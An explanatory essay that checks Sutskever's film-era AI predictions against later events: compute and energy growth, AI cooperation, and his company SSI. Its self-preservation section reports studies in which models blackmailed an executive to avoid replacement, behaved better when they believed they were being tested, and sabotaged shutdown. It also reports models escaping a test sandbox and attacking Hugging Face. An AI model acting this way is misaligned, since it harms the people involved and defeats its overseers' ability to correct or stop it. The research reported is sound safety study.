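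Other witnesses agreed with Sutskever on the central point. Murati testified that Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. But she had supplied most of Sutskever's evidence, so her testimony mostly repeats it.

Toner is more useful here because she could speak about the board's own dealings with Altman. She said there was "no one single cause" for the dismissal, and described a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and candour and his resistance to the board's oversight. On her account, the directors had enough reason to act if they believed Altman might not tell them about a frightening AI system, even if they had never seen one.

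The jury did not have to decide whether that belief was fair. According to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), jurors took less than two hours to side with OpenAI and Altman, whose lawyers had argued that Musk knew about the plans for a for-profit company and sued too late. Musk said he would appeal.

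## How do the film's claims compare with what has happened since?

Only two of Sutskever's predictions in the film include numbers. He expects the first AGIs to use as much energy as 10 million homes, and computers for neural networks to become perhaps 100,000 times faster within a few years. The energy figure looks much less far-fetched now than it did in 2019. The speed figure is either nearly right or badly wrong, depending on what he meant by a computer.

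### Ten million homes

An average American home uses about 10,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, an average draw of 1.2 kilowatts, so ten million homes draw about 12 gigawatts. A Guardian reader who pictured British homes, which typically use a quarter as much, would arrive at about 3 gigawatts. Sutskever lived in the United States, so 12 gigawatts is the fairer reading.

In 2019 a data centre drawing 0.1 gigawatts was very large. The chipmaker NVIDIA (2025) has since announced a letter of intent with OpenAI for data centres that would draw at least 10 gigawatts and hold millions of its chips, with the first gigawatt due in the second half of 2026. The letter doesn't oblige anyone to finish the project, and it covers several sites, whereas the AGI in the film sounds like a single installation.

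Single data centres are still well short of 12 gigawatts. The research group Epoch AI, which tracks large ones through satellite images and permits, expected several to reach about one gigawatt during 2026. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2025 that Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana could eventually grow to five gigawatts. But Sutskever was talking about the first AGIs, not today's models, and plans on this scale make his guess look reasonable.

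### A hundred thousand times faster

A 100,000-fold increase takes about 17 doublings. Over the seven years since 2019, that would mean one doubling every five months.

Individual chips haven't come close. NVIDIA's best data-centre chip in 2019, the V100, could do about 125 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. The B200, released about five years later, does roughly 2,250 trillion in the same format. NVIDIA rates its newest design, Rubin, at 50,000 trillion, but on 4-bit numbers, which are far less precise.

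Total computing power has grown faster because companies also buy more chips. Epoch AI estimated that the combined power of all installed NVIDIA chips had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. It estimated that the computing used to train the leading models grew four- to fivefold a year, because developers also give each model a larger share of their chips and train it for longer. The table extends both rates to 2026, although Epoch AI made the estimates in 2024 and 2025.

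| Measure | Growth since 2019 | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| One chip, 16-bit numbers (V100 to B200) | 18 times | about 4 |
| One chip, 16-bit then 4-bit numbers (V100 to Rubin) | 400 times | about 9 |
| All installed NVIDIA chips | about 340 times | about 8 |
| Computing used to train a leading model | 16,000 to 78,000 times | 14 to 16 |
| Sutskever's forecast | 100,000 times | about 17 |

If he meant chips, he was wrong by a factor of hundreds. If he meant a whole data centre working on one model for months, he was close, but "faster" was misleading because the increase comes largely from spending more money.

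### Solar panels

Nobody can yet judge Sutskever's forecast about solar panels and data centres covering the earth. He gave no date and was describing a world that already has AGI, so the small area they cover today isn't evidence against it.

Solar panels in a sunny place produce about a quarter of their rated output over a year, so a 12-gigawatt data centre would need about 48 gigawatts of them. At 2.4 hectares per megawatt, they would cover nearly 1,200 square kilometres, somewhat less than Greater London. Covering the world's land would take more than 100,000 such installations. Sutskever's forecast therefore depends on demand for computing continuing to grow long after the first AGI, and current figures can't show whether it will.

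The Daily Grail's *Future Slop*, a hostile blog post, reports that Altman made a similar claim to the podcaster Theo Von, saying that data centres may eventually cover the planet. Altman and Sutskever ran the same laboratory for years, so this is hardly independent support.

### Do AI models try to preserve themselves?

Sutskever warned that badly programmed AGIs would put their own survival above everything else. Researchers can't test that on an AGI, but they have looked for milder versions of the behaviour in existing models.

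In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues, working with Anthropic, tested 16 models from several developers. Each model handled email for an invented company. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon and that he was having an affair. In a version where the company's new direction also conflicted with the model's assigned goal, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

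These percentages don't predict how often a model would do this at work. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, and they knew of no such case in real use. Opus 4 also blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in under 7% of those where it wrote that it was in a test. This makes tests less reassuring, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere.

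Palisade Research, a non-profit, ran a simpler experiment the same summer. A model worked through a series of maths problems until it saw a warning that requesting the next one would shut down the computer. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown, o3 still sabotaged it in 7 of 100.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that ambiguous instructions caused the sabotage. The prompt instructed the model both to finish the problems and to accept shutdown, without specifying which mattered more. When they rewrote the prompt to give shutdown priority, the sabotage stopped in the models they tried. Palisade later reported that some models, including newer ones, still interfered with shutdown despite explicit instructions not to.

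All these models are now old. The results fit instrumental convergence better than they fit Sutskever's own explanation, because the models had tasks that staying switched on helped them complete, but had not descended from generations of rivals that survived by resisting shutdown. Their resistance also fell far short of putting survival "above all else", since a change of wording was sometimes enough to stop it.

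In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. 余 (2026), in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*, an article for the Chinese site Huxiu, reports OpenAI's explanation that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model breached the platform by mistake during internal testing. That account doesn't suggest that the models were trying to survive or copy themselves. But Boudry's claim that AI remains domesticated assumes that developers can contain their models, and OpenAI failed to do so here.

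### Racing and cooperation

Since the film came out, OpenAI has described the pressure that Sutskever expected a race to create. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped a training sandbox, and says it did so "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI has an interest in stressing this, because it wants its rivals to accept the same restraints. Still, the pause shows that competition hasn't made caution impossible.

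On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a common measure. It is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step, so a lower score is better. As Constantin points out, they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Perplexity also measures only ability, so two models with the same score could differ greatly in how likely they are to deceive their operators.

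The idea goes back to Sutskever's time at the company. In May 2023 he, Altman and Brockman wrote OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, which suggested that governments could set up a joint project for the leading developers to join, or that everyone could agree to limit how much capability grew each year. The joint project is close to what Sutskever asks for in the film. The three also wanted "strong public oversight" of the most powerful systems, but admitted that they didn't yet know how to design it. Three and a half years later, Altman and Brockman were pursuing something like the annual limit and still had no way to enforce it.

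Companies do cooperate a little. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety problems, which Sutskever calls "a first small step" towards something he had predicted about three years earlier. After the attack on Hugging Face, NVIDIA formed an alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, IBM and others to build and share open-source safety tools. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose race worries people most, didn't join.

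Sutskever wanted countries to build AGI together, and governments have done less than he hoped. On 1 November 2023, the day before the Guardian published the film, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm and promised cooperation. At a follow-up summit in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement. In September 2026, Altman asked the UN Security Council for shared standards. Outlook Business' *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also called for common standards and closer cooperation between governments and companies. Under common standards, each country and company would still build its own AI.

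### From OpenAI to Safe Superintelligence

The superalignment team that Sutskever led from July 2023 worked on how people can supervise a system much smarter than they are, a problem the film barely touches. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns, Sutskever and colleagues used a weak model in place of the human supervisors. They trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as able as GPT-2, mistakes included. On language tasks, the resulting model typically performed at a level between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which was better than the weak model but well short of GPT-4's full ability. This research method is a clear advance on the film's advice to program AGIs correctly, but it doesn't solve the problem.

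Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. A month later he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross. They meant to build a safe superintelligence without the distraction of revenue targets and product launches, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). Gross, its first chief executive, left for Meta in 2025, after Sutskever had refused Meta's offer to buy SSI. SSI is an odd answer to the danger of an AI race, because it shields its own researchers from market pressure but also adds another competitor.

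Computing power was very important to Sutskever's argument in the film, but his views had changed by November 2025, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him for *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He called 2020 to 2025 an "age of scaling", when companies improved models mainly by making them bigger, and said another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform everything. He said the models lacked generalisation, the ability to apply what one has learned to new situations. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but has a worse career than a gifted classmate who practised for 100.

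In 2025, Sutskever expected existing methods to "go some distance and then peter out", though he thought the models would keep improving. A year later there was little sign of a slowdown. Outlook Business describes GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's 2026 model, as bringing advances in science, software engineering and computer use. His forecast could still be right, because he gave 5 to 20 years for a system that learns as well as a person. But his examples of clumsy AI, such as a model that fixes one bug by bringing back another, describe the models of 2025.

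He had also grown dissatisfied with the term AGI. In the film, it means a system that can do any job better than a person. He told Patel that by such a standard "a human being is not an AGI", because people lack most of the necessary knowledge and learn on the job. He now pictures a superintelligence as something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. This changes the safety problem, because developers can't finish checking such a system before its release if it will keep learning afterwards.

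Partly for that reason, he had come to favour releasing AI in stages. SSI's original plan was a "straight shot" to superintelligence, without selling any products along the way. By 2025 he thought people couldn't properly imagine powerful AI until they saw it, and that seeing it would make companies "much more paranoid" and push governments to act. Patel added that aircraft and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them. Sutskever's own warnings show the limit of this comparison, since engineers might not get a chance to correct a failure in a sufficiently powerful AI as they can after an aircraft crash.

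In the film, Sutskever wanted an AGI to care deeply for humans. He later proposed an AI that cares about all sentient life, which he thought might be easier to build because the AI would itself be sentient. He pointed to human empathy for animals as a sign that such concern can arise naturally, though he conceded that one might think this empathy "not big enough". His highway analogy in the film uses people's treatment of animals to make the opposite point. Patel objected that most sentient beings might eventually be AIs, which would leave humans a small minority among those the AI cares for. Sutskever accepted that his criterion might not be the best one.

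He suggested it would also help if the most powerful superintelligence "was somehow capped", but wasn't sure how to do it. Altman and Brockman's proposal a year later is an attempt at much the same thing.

Sutskever no longer argued from natural selection. He talked about evolution at length, but mainly because he was puzzled by how it had made people care so reliably about their standing with others. He had also stopped asking for a single international project. He expected several developers to reach superintelligence at roughly the same time, and hoped that competition would lead them to specialise. He thought the important thing was that the first few systems cared about people or other sentient beings, which is close to his earlier concern about the "beliefs and desires of the first AGIs".

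Sutskever's long-term solution is much stranger than anything in the film. He said that if every person had an AI to earn money and argue politics for them, people would stop taking part in their own affairs. To stay involved, they might have to become part AI themselves through an advanced brain implant. He said he didn't like this solution.

He had also become more concerned with the people in charge, whom he hardly mentions in the film. In his deposition the month before, he said that whoever runs AGI will most likely be "very good with the way of power".

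Sutskever's central prediction hasn't changed. *Quote of the day* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) gives his more recent version, that AI will eventually be able to do everything people can.

### SSI in 2026

By the summer of 2026 SSI had raised more than $7 billion and was valued at $32 billion, but it had published no notable research and had nothing to sell. On 27 July NVIDIA (2026) and SSI announced a long-term partnership that would increase SSI's computing power tenfold. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, quotes SSI as saying, "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling." The companies didn't disclose how much NVIDIA invested, but Verdict cites a Bloomberg report that put it at $5 billion.

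This fits what Sutskever told Patel, which was that researchers needed a new idea before it was worth buying more computing power, not that computing power was useless. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*, he says SSI's work concerns "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions", and the company relied mainly on Google's chips before NVIDIA invested. NVIDIA says it invested after gaining rare access to SSI's secret research. That is some evidence that the research is promising, but NVIDIA also gains a large customer from its main rival in chips.

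SSI seems to have dropped its plan to release nothing before superintelligence. In late August Gavin Baker, an SSI investor, said the company would launch its first language model within days, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). According to unconfirmed reports, the model could update its own weights while reading and so keep what it learned, whereas other models lose new information when a conversation ends. That would match the 15-year-old student Sutskever had described, but SSI had confirmed none of it. Globes also reported that investors were thought to be pressing him to show progress towards a product, the kind of pressure he had founded the company to avoid. SSI does not appear to have released the model by early December 2026.
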